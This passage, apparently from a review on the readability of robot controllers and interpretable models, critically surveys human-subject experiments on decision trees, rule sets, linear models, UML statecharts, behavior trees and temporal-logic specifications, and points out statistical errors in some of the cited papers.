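The researchers chose animals so that every participant would know the subject equally well. But someone who sees "feathers: yes" in the description can answer "bird" without consulting the tree. This may partly explain the high scores in the classify task, and a score of 98 percent leaves little room for model size to make a visible difference.

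### Lines, new concepts and repeated conditions

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave participants rules about what a fictional alien likes to eat or which medicine suits its symptoms. One line might recommend dairy or vegetables if the alien is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. Every question concerned a different alien, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge or on their previous answer. They predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given one suited the alien, or said whether changing one fact about the alien would change that result.

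Each of the six experiments, three on food and three matching ones on medicine, had 150 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The first pair varied the length of the rule set (2, 5 or 10 lines) and the number of terms in each line's recommendation (2 or 5). The second varied the number of new concepts from 1 to 5. A new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. In the foraging controller, for example, "loaded" might stand for "holding an item and away from the nest". Every participant in this pair saw some rule sets that spelled out the combination each time and others that defined it once under a name. The third pair varied the number of lines in which each condition appeared, from two to five, and kept the length of the rule set fixed.

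Lage and colleagues measured these effects on response time, counting only correct answers:

| Change | Extra time, food | Extra time, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more new concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 7.9 s | 13 s |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

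The effects of new concepts and of naming them were statistically significant for both food and medicine, and the effect of repetition was significant for neither. The paper's text describes the effect of the number of lines and terms as significant for food but not for medicine, but the p-values in its table suggest the opposite (for lines, 0.003 with food and 0.00001 with medicine). This effect had the same direction for both.

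By these figures, going from 2 lines to 10 adds eight or nine seconds to a reader's time, about as much as adding one or two new concepts. The kind of question had a larger effect than either. Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than plain predictions, and people got them wrong more often.

None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on correctness. Lage and colleagues suggest that this is because they told people to put accuracy first and speed second, so any difficulty showed up in response times instead. In their pilot studies, a time limit greatly reduced accuracy. The selection of participants also matters. Lage and colleagues analyzed only 367 of the 900 recruits, excluding the rest mainly for failing the practice questions, so those who remained had already shown that they could read such rules.

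Named concepts slowed readers down, even though programmers name things to make code easier to read. Readers had to look up each definition, and the next alien came with new rules, so learning a name never helped later. A designer who studies one controller for an afternoon uses each name many times. Lage and colleagues also cite Schmid and colleagues (2016), who found that recognizable intermediate concepts sometimes speed up predictions.

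### The same rules in another layout

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared these formats using credit-scoring models and business students who had never used any of the formats. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the students classified a case, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The study measured correctness, time and confidence, and decision tables performed best.

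The tables were single-hit, which means that exactly one entry fits any case. The foraging controller looks like this as a single-hit table:

| Holding an item? | At the nest? | Item in view? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Any | Open the gripper |
| Yes | No | Any | Drive to the nest |
| No | Any | Yes | Drive to the item and grasp it |
| No | Any | No | Wander |

The table and the written-out version of the rule list both have eight conditions instead of four, but neither requires the reader to remember which earlier lines failed. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) compared rule lists with sets of independent rules. People were faster and more accurate with the independent rules, according to both Lage and colleagues and *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022).

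Tables are not always the best format. Yuan and colleagues describe one experiment on investment strategies in which trees worked better than tables, and another in which structured if-then-else text worked better than both when people had to find the conditions that lead to a given action. They also report that lining up the same feature in the same column makes rules much faster to read but barely changes accuracy. The best format seems to depend on the question, so a ranking from credit scoring may not carry over to robot controllers.

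### Two inputs or eight

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its size is the number of inputs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, showed linear models of apartment prices to 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk in four experiments. The models used either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some people saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation differed.

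In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight weights of the eight-input model guessed worst, behind even people who saw no weights. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same results. Working out the eight-input model's prediction takes eight multiplications and a sum, which few people will do in their heads. Other researchers have tested whether the number of such operations predicts human performance.

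Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, the model's predictions were more accurate than people's own estimates, so participants would have done best to follow the model. Those who saw the small, visible model followed it no more closely than those who saw the large, hidden one. In the first experiment they reported being a quarter of a point more confident in it on a five-point scale, but this difference did not appear in the second.

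The last apartments were included to test whether people notice a bad prediction. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models add $350,000 for each bathroom, so the bathrooms alone added more than a million dollars, making the predicted price far too high. People who saw the weights corrected this price less than people who saw no weights. The same thing happened in the second experiment.

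Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted readers from the odd apartment, and that readers who had just worked out the model's high price kept their own estimates close to it. Their other two experiments support this explanation. The difference disappeared when 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they saw the model. It returned in the last experiment, which had 800 participants and used only the two-input model, but not among those who read a warning that the apartment was unusual.

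This is a problem for the idea that a small controller makes faults easy to find. Someone tracing the foraging controller may work out that the robot will drive home with an empty gripper, and accept this because it matches the diagram. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also note that they designed the odd apartments by reading the model's weights, which let them see that it overvalued bathrooms and predict where it would fail. Reading a model in advance to look for faults is closer to what Scheper and colleagues did with the DelFly tree than to what the participants did, which was to estimate the prices of a dozen apartments after being offered a few dollars.

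### Preferring a model and predicting it

In *User-oriented assessment of classification model understandability*, Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 50 students to compare pairs of models from three algorithms that learn trees and three that learn rules. Lage and colleagues cite the study as finding that larger models can sometimes be easier to interpret, while Piltaver and colleagues cite it as finding that understandability tends to fall as complexity grows. Both could be true of different pairs. The students gave opinions about which model was easier to understand, and these don't show whether they could have used it correctly.

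*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) argues that people can prefer longer rules. It is about plausibility, or how believable a rule seems, which differs from simulatability. For example, "if the robot holds an item, it drives to the nest" may seem less convincing than "if the robot holds an item, is away from the nest and has enough battery, it drives to the nest". The longer rule sounds more carefully considered, but it takes more checks to apply and leaves the reader to guess what happens when the battery is low.

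Preferences can also agree with performance. Participants in Lage and colleagues' experiments rated longer rule sets and those with more new concepts as harder to use, and they also took longer to use them. Lage and colleagues point out that working faster on Mechanical Turk means a higher rate of pay, so their participants had a reason to prefer rule sets they could use quickly. The size of the rules had no clear effect on correctness, so the ratings could match performance only on speed.

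Piltaver and colleagues compared a decision tree that splits two ways with an equivalent one that splits three ways. Most people strongly preferred one of them, but they were evenly divided over which. A preference may therefore reveal little, and a designer who asked only a few colleagues could easily get a confident answer in either direction.

### When a learned program harms its reader

In 1988 Donald Michie proposed an "ultra-strong" criterion for machine learning, under which a program has to teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than people who studied only the examples. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) turned this into something an experiment can measure. According to *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020), they define a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people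 can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly and without seeing it again. They also define inspection time as how long people study the program first, and textual complexity as the number of symbols in it.

A test in which people cannot look at the model again is harder than the tests with trees and rule sets, where the model stays in view. Muggleton and colleagues found that people who had read a learned logic program classified new examples better than people who had not.

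Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, asked whether explanations from a program can also do harm. They define the effect as the accuracy of people who studied the examples with an explanation minus the accuracy of people who studied the examples alone, so a negative number means that the explanation did harm.

Their task was a disguised version of tic-tac-toe called the Island Game. A player wins by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. The researchers used a program that had learned how to win in one, two or three moves, and turned its rules into text and pictures. The rule for winning in two moves is short. The player must make a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is free. To win in three, the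 player must make a move that creates one pair and lets them apply the two-move rule after the opponent replies.

Ninety people on Mechanical Turk took part. Ai and colleagues analyzed 58 whose first scores were near the average, half of whom received explanations. Afterwards, the group with explanations did better than the group without on two-move wins (p = 0.028), but there was no difference on one-move wins. On three-move wins, the performance of the group with explanations fell after the explanation (p = 0.005).

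Ai and colleagues explain this with what they call a cognitive window. A learned program helps people only if it meets two conditions.

The first limits how much there is to learn. Ai and colleagues assume that people learn a rule by searching through possible rules, and they estimate the number of candidates as

*m*ⁿ × *p*^((1 + *j*)*n*)

where *n* is the number of clauses (lines) in the program, *m* the number of templates that a clause can follow, *p* the number of basic concepts and *j* the largest number of conditions in a clause. In the Island Game *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2, so each extra clause multiplies the candidates by 32. Two clauses give 1,024 candidates, four give about a million, and seven, the length of the full three-move rule, give about 34 billion. If the number exceeds what a group of people can handle, the program should harm them.

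The second condition is that the program can help only if applying it takes less effort than solving the problem from the bare rules of the game. Ai and colleagues measure effort by adding up the symbols in everything a reader has to evaluate. A board counts as 10 units, one for the board and one for each of its nine squares, and working out a single move takes 34. The two-move rule meets this condition because counting pairs is a shortcut that saves the player from imagining every reply. The one-move rule offers no shortcut, which would explain why it didn't help.

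This account fits the results, but Ai and colleagues based part of it on the same data. They estimated the limit from participants' written descriptions of their strategies, which seldom covered more than two clauses in the Mechanical Turk group or four among students at the University of Bamberg. They then attributed the harm to the fact that seven clauses exceeds both numbers. A stronger test would estimate the limit in one group and use it to predict the harm in another. The three-move rule also addresses a harder problem than the two-move rule, so its length may not be the cause of the harm.

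The samples were also small. Only nine of the Bamberg students had suitable first scores, and they showed no clear effect. Three earlier trials with ordinary tic-tac-toe also found no consistent effect, perhaps because most adults already play it well. The evidence that a long program can harm its readers comes from only one group of 29 people.

Even so, a limit on both memory and effort suits controllers better than a single count does. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) links this limit to Michie's older idea of a "human window", a class of programs that balance how much a person has to remember against how much they have to compute. The estimates of two and four clauses are also well below the seven items that Emunds and colleagues cite in support of their short game-playing program, although a clause can hold several items. A 2025 follow-up, *Ultra Strong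 Machine Learning*, concerns explanations written by language models, which according to its subtitle do not yet suffice to teach people an active learning strategy.

### Where size costs time and where it costs correct answers

| Study | Sizes compared | Effect on correctness | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piltaver and colleagues | Trees with 3 to 11 leaves, answers at depth 1 to 7 | None significant | Longer for deeper answers, and for more leaves if the question is hard |
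| Lage and colleagues | Rule sets of 2 to 10 lines, 1 to 5 new concepts | None significant | About 1 s per line and 6 s per concept |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Linear models with 2 or 8 inputs | Two visible weights helped prediction, eight hurt it | Not among the outcomes |
| Ai and colleagues | Game rules of up to 7 clauses | Better after a short rule, worse after the longest | Not compared |

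Larger trees and rule sets reliably take longer to read. Size affected correctness only in the apartment and Island Game studies. The most likely reason is that people in the apartment study could see the model but had to do its arithmetic in their heads, and people in the Island Game had to remember the rules. When a tree or rule set is on the screen, a person can follow the path with a finger, so a longer path just takes more time.

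If this is right, the same controller could slow one reader down and lead another to make mistakes. A designer at a desk can trace a larger behavior tree slowly and still get the right action. An operator beside a moving robot, who has to recall the controller and answer within seconds, is closer to the Island Game players and the hurried participants in Lage and colleagues' pilot studies.

These experiments covered a narrow range of sizes, with at most 20 nodes in a tree and 10 lines in a rule set. The swarm controllers from Maple, with at most 13 nodes, fall inside this range, but the DelFly tree had 32 nodes before its designers pruned it, and the behavior tree for fetching five cubes has 80. Lage and colleagues fitted a linear trend to results for rule sets of 2, 5 and 10 lines, which cannot show whether each added line causes more difficulty in longer sets. A reader of an 80-node tree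 might need more time, or might lose track and start to guess.

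## Experiments with state-machine diagrams, behavior trees and program code

Software engineers have also run experiments on notations that require the reader to track a current state. Most of these experiments use statecharts, the state-machine diagrams of the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for designing software. The readers were mainly computer science students, with some professional developers. Both groups are more like the people who design robot controllers than paid online volunteers are.

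### Counting the parts of a statechart

In *Defining Metrics for UML Statechart Diagrams in a Methodological Way*, Genero, Miranda and Piattini (2003) proposed counts for the size and structural complexity of statecharts and tested them as indicators of understandability. They wanted to give designers an early warning from the diagram alone.

In a later experiment from the same research group, teachers and students at the University of Castilla-La Mancha answered questions about 20 statecharts that differed widely on these counts. Cruz-Lemus, Genero and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing the understandability of UML statechart diagrams with composite states*, report that simple states, transitions, guards and activities influenced understanding most. A simple state contains no other states, a guard is a condition that must hold before a transition can happen, and an activity is what the system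 does while in a state.

The usual total of states and transitions covers only two of these four. Two machines can have the same total even if each transition tests one condition in the first machine and three in the second. The experiment therefore supports counting but suggests that a count should include the conditions. It is harder to say which of the four causes the difficulty, because a diagram with more states usually has more transitions and activities too.

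Cruz-Lemus, Maes and colleagues (2007), in *The Impact of Structural Complexity on the Understandability of UML Statechart Diagrams*, used data from three experiments to build a formula that predicts how understandable a diagram is. They used a type of regression suited to experiments in which each person answers questions about several diagrams, and they call the result preliminary. Such a formula would suit a search program better than a plain node count, since its weights come from data on readers. But a roboticist would first need to know that it predicts how well new readers do on new diagrams, including diagrams of robot controllers.

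The best diagram also seems to depend on the type of system. Cruz-Lemus and colleagues cite two experiments by Otero and Dolado (2004) that compared statecharts with sequence diagrams, which show messages in the order objects send them, and collaboration diagrams, which show which objects exchange messages. Otero and Dolado concluded that sequence diagrams are best for understanding management software, and statecharts for real-time reactive systems, which respond continually to events around them. A robot controller is a reactive system, so this is a point in favor of state machines, though the experiments did not include behavior trees.

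### Grouping states inside other states

A statechart can have states inside other states. In UML, the outer state is called a composite state, and an arrow leaving its border applies to every state inside it.

In the foraging machine, a designer could put Return and Drop inside a composite state called Loaded, with one arrow from its border to Search that the robot follows when the gripper is empty. This arrow replaces the old exit from Drop and also covers Return, so a robot that loses its item on the way home starts searching again. The other repair, adding a sixth transition to the flat machine, gives four states and six transitions. The nested machine has five states, counting Loaded, and five transitions. Both add up to ten, so the two repairs are the same size by this count.

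A reader of the nested machine who wants to know what can happen in Return has to check the arrow leaving Loaded as well as the arrows leaving Return. Designers often assume that grouping is worth this extra work because it divides a complicated system into smaller parts.

In *Evaluating the Effect of Composite States*, Cruz-Lemus, Genero and colleagues tested this assumption in 2005 with two groups of computer science students. The 55 students at the University of Murcia were in their fourth year and had completed a course that covered UML. The 178 at the University of Alicante had only a few months' experience, and most learned about composite states in the training session just before the experiment.

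Each student received a diagram of a cash machine and a diagram of a phone call, one with composite states and the other without. The two versions of each system were conceptually identical. Students answered six simulatability questions about each diagram, of the type that a test of a robot controller would need. Some asked which state the system would reach after certain events, and one asked for the shortest sequence of events between two states. For the foraging robot, a question might ask which state the robot reaches if it starts in Search, an item comes into view, and the gripper closes on it. The answer is Return.

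The researchers measured efficiency by dividing each student's correct answers by the time taken. The experienced students averaged 0.0242 with composite states and 0.0153 without, so they were 58 percent more efficient with them. The beginners averaged 0.0150 with composite states and 0.0181 without, so they were 17 percent less efficient with them. The unit appears to be correct answers per second, in which case six correct answers would take the experienced students about four minutes with composite states and six and a half without, and the beginners almost seven minutes with them and five and a half without.

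Cruz-Lemus and colleagues concluded that composite states help people who have some experience with them. This may be right, but the groups came from different universities and differed in more than experience. The experienced students were also less efficient than the beginners with the flat diagrams, which experience can't explain.

### Five experiments, scored by correct answers

In their 2009 paper, Cruz-Lemus and colleagues rescored these two experiments by correct answers alone, arguing that time measures how quickly people work but not how well. They ran three more experiments, on a cash machine, an alarm clock and a digital watch. All the diagrams had between 10 and 25 states.

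| Readers | System | Correct with composite states | Correct without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 experienced students | Cash machine | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| | Phone call | 92.9% | 95.1% |
| 178 beginners | Cash machine | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| | Phone call | 89.8% | 94.9% |
| 14 PhD students | Cash machine | 68.4% | 79.6% |
| | Alarm clock | 78.6% | 86.7% |
| 13 undergraduates | Cash machine | 90.8% | 91.7% |
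| | Alarm clock | 94.8% | 86.7% |
| 24 professionals | Digital watch | 75.0% | 64.2% |

The flat diagram did better in six of the nine comparisons. The experienced students got slightly more answers right with the flat diagrams, so their large gain in efficiency from composite states came entirely from answering faster. Because the 2009 paper leaves out time, it also leaves out the best evidence in favor of composite states. When scores are above 90 percent, one diagram also can't score much higher than another, as with the animal decision trees that Piltaver and colleagues tested.

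The three later experiments added two tests, which participants took after the researchers had collected the diagrams. In one, participants filled in missing words in a description of the system, which measured what they remembered. In the other, they used what they had learned to answer questions or solve problems.

The 24 professionals worked at a Spanish software company, and each studied only one version of the watch. Those who had the nested diagram scored 10.8 points higher than the other group on questions they answered with the diagram in view. On problems they solved without it, they scored 36.9 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the other group. They remembered less, filling in 77.5 percent of the missing words, compared with 89.2 percent. Cruz-Lemus and colleagues report that all three differences are statistically significant.

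The significance tests behind this claim look wrong. For the questions with the diagram in view, the reported *F*, which compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, is 257.6. With 12 people in each group, averages of 75.0 and 64.2 percent, and standard deviations of about 15 points, *F* should be about 3.1, which corresponds to a *p* of about 0.09. Testing whether the groups' averages differ from zero, instead of from each other, produces the reported value, and the same mistake reproduces the other two *F* values. The paper's separate meta-analysis, which combines the five experiments, gives *p* = 0.088 for the first difference, 0.173 for the second and 0.011 for the third, so only the loss of memory is significant. The professionals may have understood the nested diagram better, but the experiment was too small to establish it.

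In the meta-analysis, composite states reduced correct answers by 0.333 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect. This figure is probably too large. For the experienced students and the cash machine, Cruz-Lemus and colleagues entered a loss of almost three standard deviations, although the averages were 95 and 97 percent. They used standard deviations of 0.0082 and 0.0042, which are impossible for those averages on a six-question test, where each score is a multiple of one sixth. The two values match the variances instead. Using their square roots as the standard deviations reduces the loss to about a quarter of a standard deviation and the combined effect to about 0.2.

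Most of this remaining effect comes from the beginners and the phone call, where composite states reduced correct answers from 94.9 to 89.8 percent (*p* = 0.002 in the meta-analysis). The paper's separate analysis of the beginners shows no significant effect, but its test values are identical to those for the 14 PhD students, so the paper probably prints the smaller experiment's results twice.

Cruz-Lemus and colleagues suspect that composite states help experienced readers and hinder beginners. The beginners' results fit this, but the 14 PhD students, whom the researchers describe as more experienced in modeling than the undergraduates, did worse with composite states on both systems. With so few students, this could be chance. The professionals were not experts in the notation either. They averaged two years of experience in object-oriented development, and only half had used UML in a real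 project, once or twice each.

Cruz-Lemus and colleagues also describe a study in which 38 students answered questions about one system drawn with no composite states, with one level of them, or with composite states inside other composite states. The version with no composite states was the easiest to understand.

In diagrams of up to 25 states, the size of most controllers that designers would call readable, grouping states does not reliably lead to more correct answers. A search program that favored nested machines because they have fewer arrows would improve its score without good reason to expect better understanding. Composite states could become useful in larger diagrams, when a flat version has too many crossing arrows to follow. Iovino and colleagues also expect state machines to lose their advantage for readers at that point.

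### Behavior trees and state machines for robot missions

Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications*, collected models of both kinds from open-source projects that use the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of software for building robots. Most of the models they sampled were shallow and moderate in size. After reading many of them, they judged that simple models are easier to understand in either format, but they did not test this on other readers.

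Two of their observations affect how to interpret size counts. Developers often reused a group of actions by copying a whole subtree or state machine and changing the copy. Copies add to the node count, but a reader who understands the original may need little extra time to understand them if the changes are easy to spot. Developers also used special nodes such as decorators (which repeat the node below them or change its result) more often when their software had a graphical editor. Without one, they tended to write this logic in ordinary code, which the node count doesn't include.

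*Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines* directly compares the two formats in a controlled experiment with end users, people who need to tell a robot what to do but are not professional programmers or roboticists. Dragule, Bainomugisha and colleagues (2025) studied how well participants understood missions, how correct the missions were and how usable participants found the tools, which were two domain-specific languages (small programming languages made for one purpose).

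They measured comprehension by asking participants for ratings, not by scoring correct answers. On a five-point scale, participants rated both formats above the neutral midpoint of three, with a negligible difference in preference. Participants rated state machines marginally higher for overall usability, which is weak support for the view of Iovino and colleagues that an operator can follow a state machine more easily.

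Ratings above the midpoint also don't mean that participants could use either format well. Dragule and colleagues conclude that end users need basic training in behavior trees, state machines, programming and robotics, and that the languages need work to improve correctness. They also recommend better interfaces and more tutorials. These recommendations suggest that participants' difficulties came partly from the tools, so the ratings reflect the two particular programs as much as the two formats.

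### When people prefer the format they read less well

In a second experiment from 2025, *Block-based or graph-based?*, Ritschel, Holmes and colleagues measured end users' performance and collected their ratings and preferences. The programs controlled a mobile robot that moves between workstations and operates machines. Each program consisted of actions that the robot performs and triggers that start them. A trigger can combine several conditions, such as "the machine has finished and the robot is free, or a person has pressed the button".

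Ritschel and colleagues built two programming tools. In one, users wrote everything with blocks that fit together like puzzle pieces, which the researchers had redesigned to make nested conditions easier to read. In the other, users wrote the actions with blocks but drew the triggers as graphs, with lines connecting each condition to the operation that used it. The researchers had good reason to expect graphs to help, since they show how each part of a nested condition contributes to the result.

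The experiment had 113 participants, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, and each was trained on one tool. Participants completed two programming tasks, answered questions about complicated triggers they had not written, and rated the tool. At the end they saw the other design and compared the two.

People who used only blocks were better on average at both writing and understanding programs, and they gave their tool higher usability ratings. But when asked to compare the two designs, both groups slightly preferred the one with graphs. Ritschel and colleagues conclude that using one consistent format matters more to end users than the best format for each part of a program.

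Ratings from people who had just worked with a tool agreed with performance, but the side-by-side comparison did not. This gives the ratings that Dragule and colleagues collected after use somewhat more weight than a preference based on looking at two diagrams, such as when a roboticist shows colleagues a behavior tree and a state machine and asks which is more readable.

A node count would also have missed the difference in performance, because the same trigger can have the same conditions and operators in both formats. A tree-shaped graph turns into blocks if each line becomes a connection between two pieces.

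The result is limited evidence about behavior trees. The graphs showed how conditions combine into one yes-or-no answer, while a behavior tree also determines the order in which the robot tries its actions. The hybrid tool also required its users to learn two formats, so some of their difficulty may have come from switching between formats rather than from the graphs.

### Whether extra constructs make code easier to follow

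Designers can also try to make a controller easier to read by adding constructs, such as composite states, to the language they write it in. *A Study on the Comprehensibility of Behavioral Programming Variants*, by Ashrov, Sturm and colleagues, tested another such construct in 2025 with 109 engineering students.

In behavioral programming, a developer builds a controller from many small threads, each of which ideally covers one requirement. A thread runs until it has to wait for the others, and its code at that point lists the events it requests, waits for and blocks. When every thread has reached such a point, the program selects an event that at least one thread requests and none blocks. The threads that requested or were waiting for that event then continue to their next stopping point.

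The foraging robot could have one thread that requests "open the gripper" at the end of each trip and another that blocks this event until the robot reaches the nest. A reader can tell whether the robot can ever drop an item elsewhere by reading only the second thread. Predicting the robot's next action is harder, because the reader has to work out what all the threads request and block at that moment. With a decision tree, predicting a single action is the easier of these two tasks.

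Context-oriented behavioral programming adds a store of facts about the world and named queries over those facts, such as "the room is occupied". The developer attaches a thread to a query, and the thread runs only while the query has an answer. Ashrov and colleagues illustrate this with a smart home that turns its lights and air conditioning on when someone is in the room, turns them off when the room is empty, and keeps the lights on in an emergency.

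In the plain version of this program, a thread that turns things on also has to check whether the person has left, so the code mixes what to do in an occupied room with how to tell that it is occupied. Contexts separate the two. As printed, the threads take 24 lines in the plain version and 12 in the version with contexts. But the context version also needs at least 18 lines to define the facts, the events that change them and the queries, so it is longer when everything a reader needs is counted.

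Ashrov and colleagues ran the experiment in Taxi, a small simulated world often used in reinforcement learning, in which a taxi picks up passengers on a grid and delivers them to one of four places. One rule they added prevented the taxi from picking up or dropping off a passenger outside the permitted places, and other additions let it refuel, avoid barriers or collect forgotten packages.

The questions went beyond predicting a single action. Some were about the order in which the program handles events. Others were about whether the code met a stated requirement, or which requirement a piece of code implemented. Designers face similar questions when they work with a controller produced by a search.

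The students who read plain behavioral programming generally gave more correct answers and were more confident in them. They were better at understanding what the system would do, detecting code that did not match its requirement, and identifying the requirement behind a piece of code. The students who read the version with contexts did better only on certain complex rules that prevented the taxi from doing something in a particular context.

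Ashrov and colleagues describe two drawbacks of contexts that could explain the general result. An event can change a stored fact, which can start or stop a thread elsewhere in the program with no visible link between the event and the thread. The reader also has to remember the current context while working out what a thread does. Readers had a similar difficulty with the rule sets that Lage and colleagues tested, taking longer when a condition was named and defined elsewhere.

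Both variants can express the same taxi behaviors, but the extra constructs let the developer organize the code around the requirements. This helps when a rule depends heavily on context, but otherwise gives the reader more to look up. However, the students were reading code they had not written. As with the named concepts in rule sets, looking things up may take less effort for a developer who works on one system for months.

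## Experiments with logical rules for robot behavior

A state machine or a behavior tree determines what a robot does at each moment. Engineers can also write rules about a whole run, such as "never open the gripper away from the nest", and let a planning program find movements that obey them. They often write such rules in temporal logic, which adds words about time to "and", "or" and "not". "Always" means a condition holds at every moment, and "eventually" means it holds at least once. "*x* until *y*" means *y* happens at some point and *x* holds up to then. In linear temporal logic, time is a series of steps, and another operator refers to the next step. Signal temporal logic works with measured quantities such as positions, and attaches a time window to "always" and "eventually".

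With G for always (globally) and F for eventually (finally), a rule for the foraging robot might look like this:

F[0, 60] (at the nest) ∧ G[0, 60] (gripper opening → at the nest)

The formula requires the robot to be at the nest at some moment in the first 60 seconds, and to open its gripper only there during that time. A robot that brings an item home obeys the rule, but so does one that drives home with nothing or one that never leaves the nest. The formula, which engineers call a specification, defines a set of permitted runs. To find out whether it is good enough, a designer has to look for an unwanted run in that set.

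*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes specifications that people supply and specifications that an algorithm learns from examples of good and sometimes bad behavior. People can write formulas directly or use structured English, a graphical interface or automatic translation from ordinary language. Learned formulas can be hard to read. Siu and colleagues quote one that requires, in English, that either *z* stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and *v* stays at or above 3.31 from 473 to 490, or else *z* reaches 1.69 at least once between 470 and 491 and *y* is below 10.54 at least once between 473 and 491. Each number applies to a specific quantity, but it takes some effort to picture what the machine is doing.

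### Judging whether a rule guarantees a win

Siu and colleagues found no paper in their audit that tested its claims on outside readers, so they ran an experiment with 62 adults. They recruited from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) volunteer pool open to the general public, and also emailed research groups that work on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems.

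The task was capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins by reaching a flag and bringing it home while avoiding the red robots, which never move. For each question, participants saw a starting map and a specification that limited blue's plans. They then chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that meets it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can meet it.
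- It is invalid, because blue can meet it and still lose.

Participants first learned the rules and the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60 and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. They earned 67 cents for every correct answer, and whoever had the most correct answers received a $25 bonus. The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols, and their syntax trees were two to four levels deep. Some appeared as raw formulas, some as decision trees, and some as indented English text with one condition per line.

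Participants averaged 13.6 correct answers out of 30, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would average 33 percent. Answering "valid" every time would have averaged about 50 percent, more than the participants did, because half of the specifications were valid.

Familiarity with formal methods, level of education, and whether the specification was in fact valid all significantly predicted correct answers. Familiarity had only a modest rank correlation with the score (0.279), and scores varied widely among the 13 people who knew the field. The education effect was no longer significant in a simple rank correlation (*p* = 0.079).

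Participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Both differences were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For a designer, wrongly approving a specification is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the approved specification lets the robot fail.

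Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Those familiar with formal methods were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong.

The format of the specification did not significantly affect accuracy, though participants preferred the English text. The English text had no unfamiliar symbols, so notation alone can't explain the difficulty.

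### Why size made no difference

Neither the number of symbols nor the depth of the formula significantly predicted correct answers. This is only weak evidence against size metrics, because the experiment was poorly suited to detecting an effect of size.

The longest specification was only about three times as long as the shortest. Siu and colleagues describe all the specifications as simple compared with the rules that most mobile robots would need. They saw a slight trend toward more errors with more symbols and greater depth, and think stronger influences may have masked the effect.

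The task may also have been too hard to show an effect of size. If people can't reliably judge a specification of 20 symbols, their accuracy can't fall much further on one of 49. The animal decision trees that Piltaver and colleagues tested had the opposite problem, since nearly everybody was right.

Statistical power is harder to assess, because Siu and colleagues report only that the *p*-values for size were above 0.05. Sixty-two people gave 30 answers each, for a total of 1,860. If those answers were independent, a comparison of the shorter half of the cases with the longer half would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of about 6.5 points. But length is a property of the specification, and there were at most 60 specifications, each with its own map. If accuracy varied between cases with a standard deviation of 20 points for unrelated reasons, such as where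 the red robots stood, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. The regression also included symbols and depth together, so if longer formulas tend to be deeper, the effect of either is harder to isolate.

Participants also had to judge whether a specification was valid, which is a different task from predicting one action by tracing a path through a tree. A robot that can move in four directions or stay put has 5³⁰ possible sequences of 30 moves, or about 9 × 10²⁰, and a valid specification has to exclude every losing one. Readers don't check the sequences one at a time, but they do have to reason about all of them, and any condition in the formula can change which ones remain. Size should matter more for this task than for tracing a path, which makes it more likely that the difficulty of the task hid an effect of size.

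The experiment is evidence against the claim that a short specification is readable because it is short. If 17 to 49 symbols were few enough to make a specification readable, the average would have been well above 45 percent. But the experiment can't show that size is irrelevant to readers.

### Making readers work through examples

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, including Siu, tested whether people would do better if they had to work through a specification instead of just looking at it. They used active learning, a teaching method in which students do something with the material. Fifty-five adults, mostly from the same MIT pool, played a simpler game in which a blue robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red one. Participants decided only whether a specification was valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50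 percent. Each judged ten specifications of 43 to 97 symbols, three to five levels deep, written with the words "always" and "eventually".

The control group answered without any extra steps, while the other two groups first had to draw paths on the map. They needed three winning paths that met the specification to answer "valid", and one losing path that met it to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the specification. The results exclude eight people who gave up on the task and four who took part while thinking aloud.

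| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
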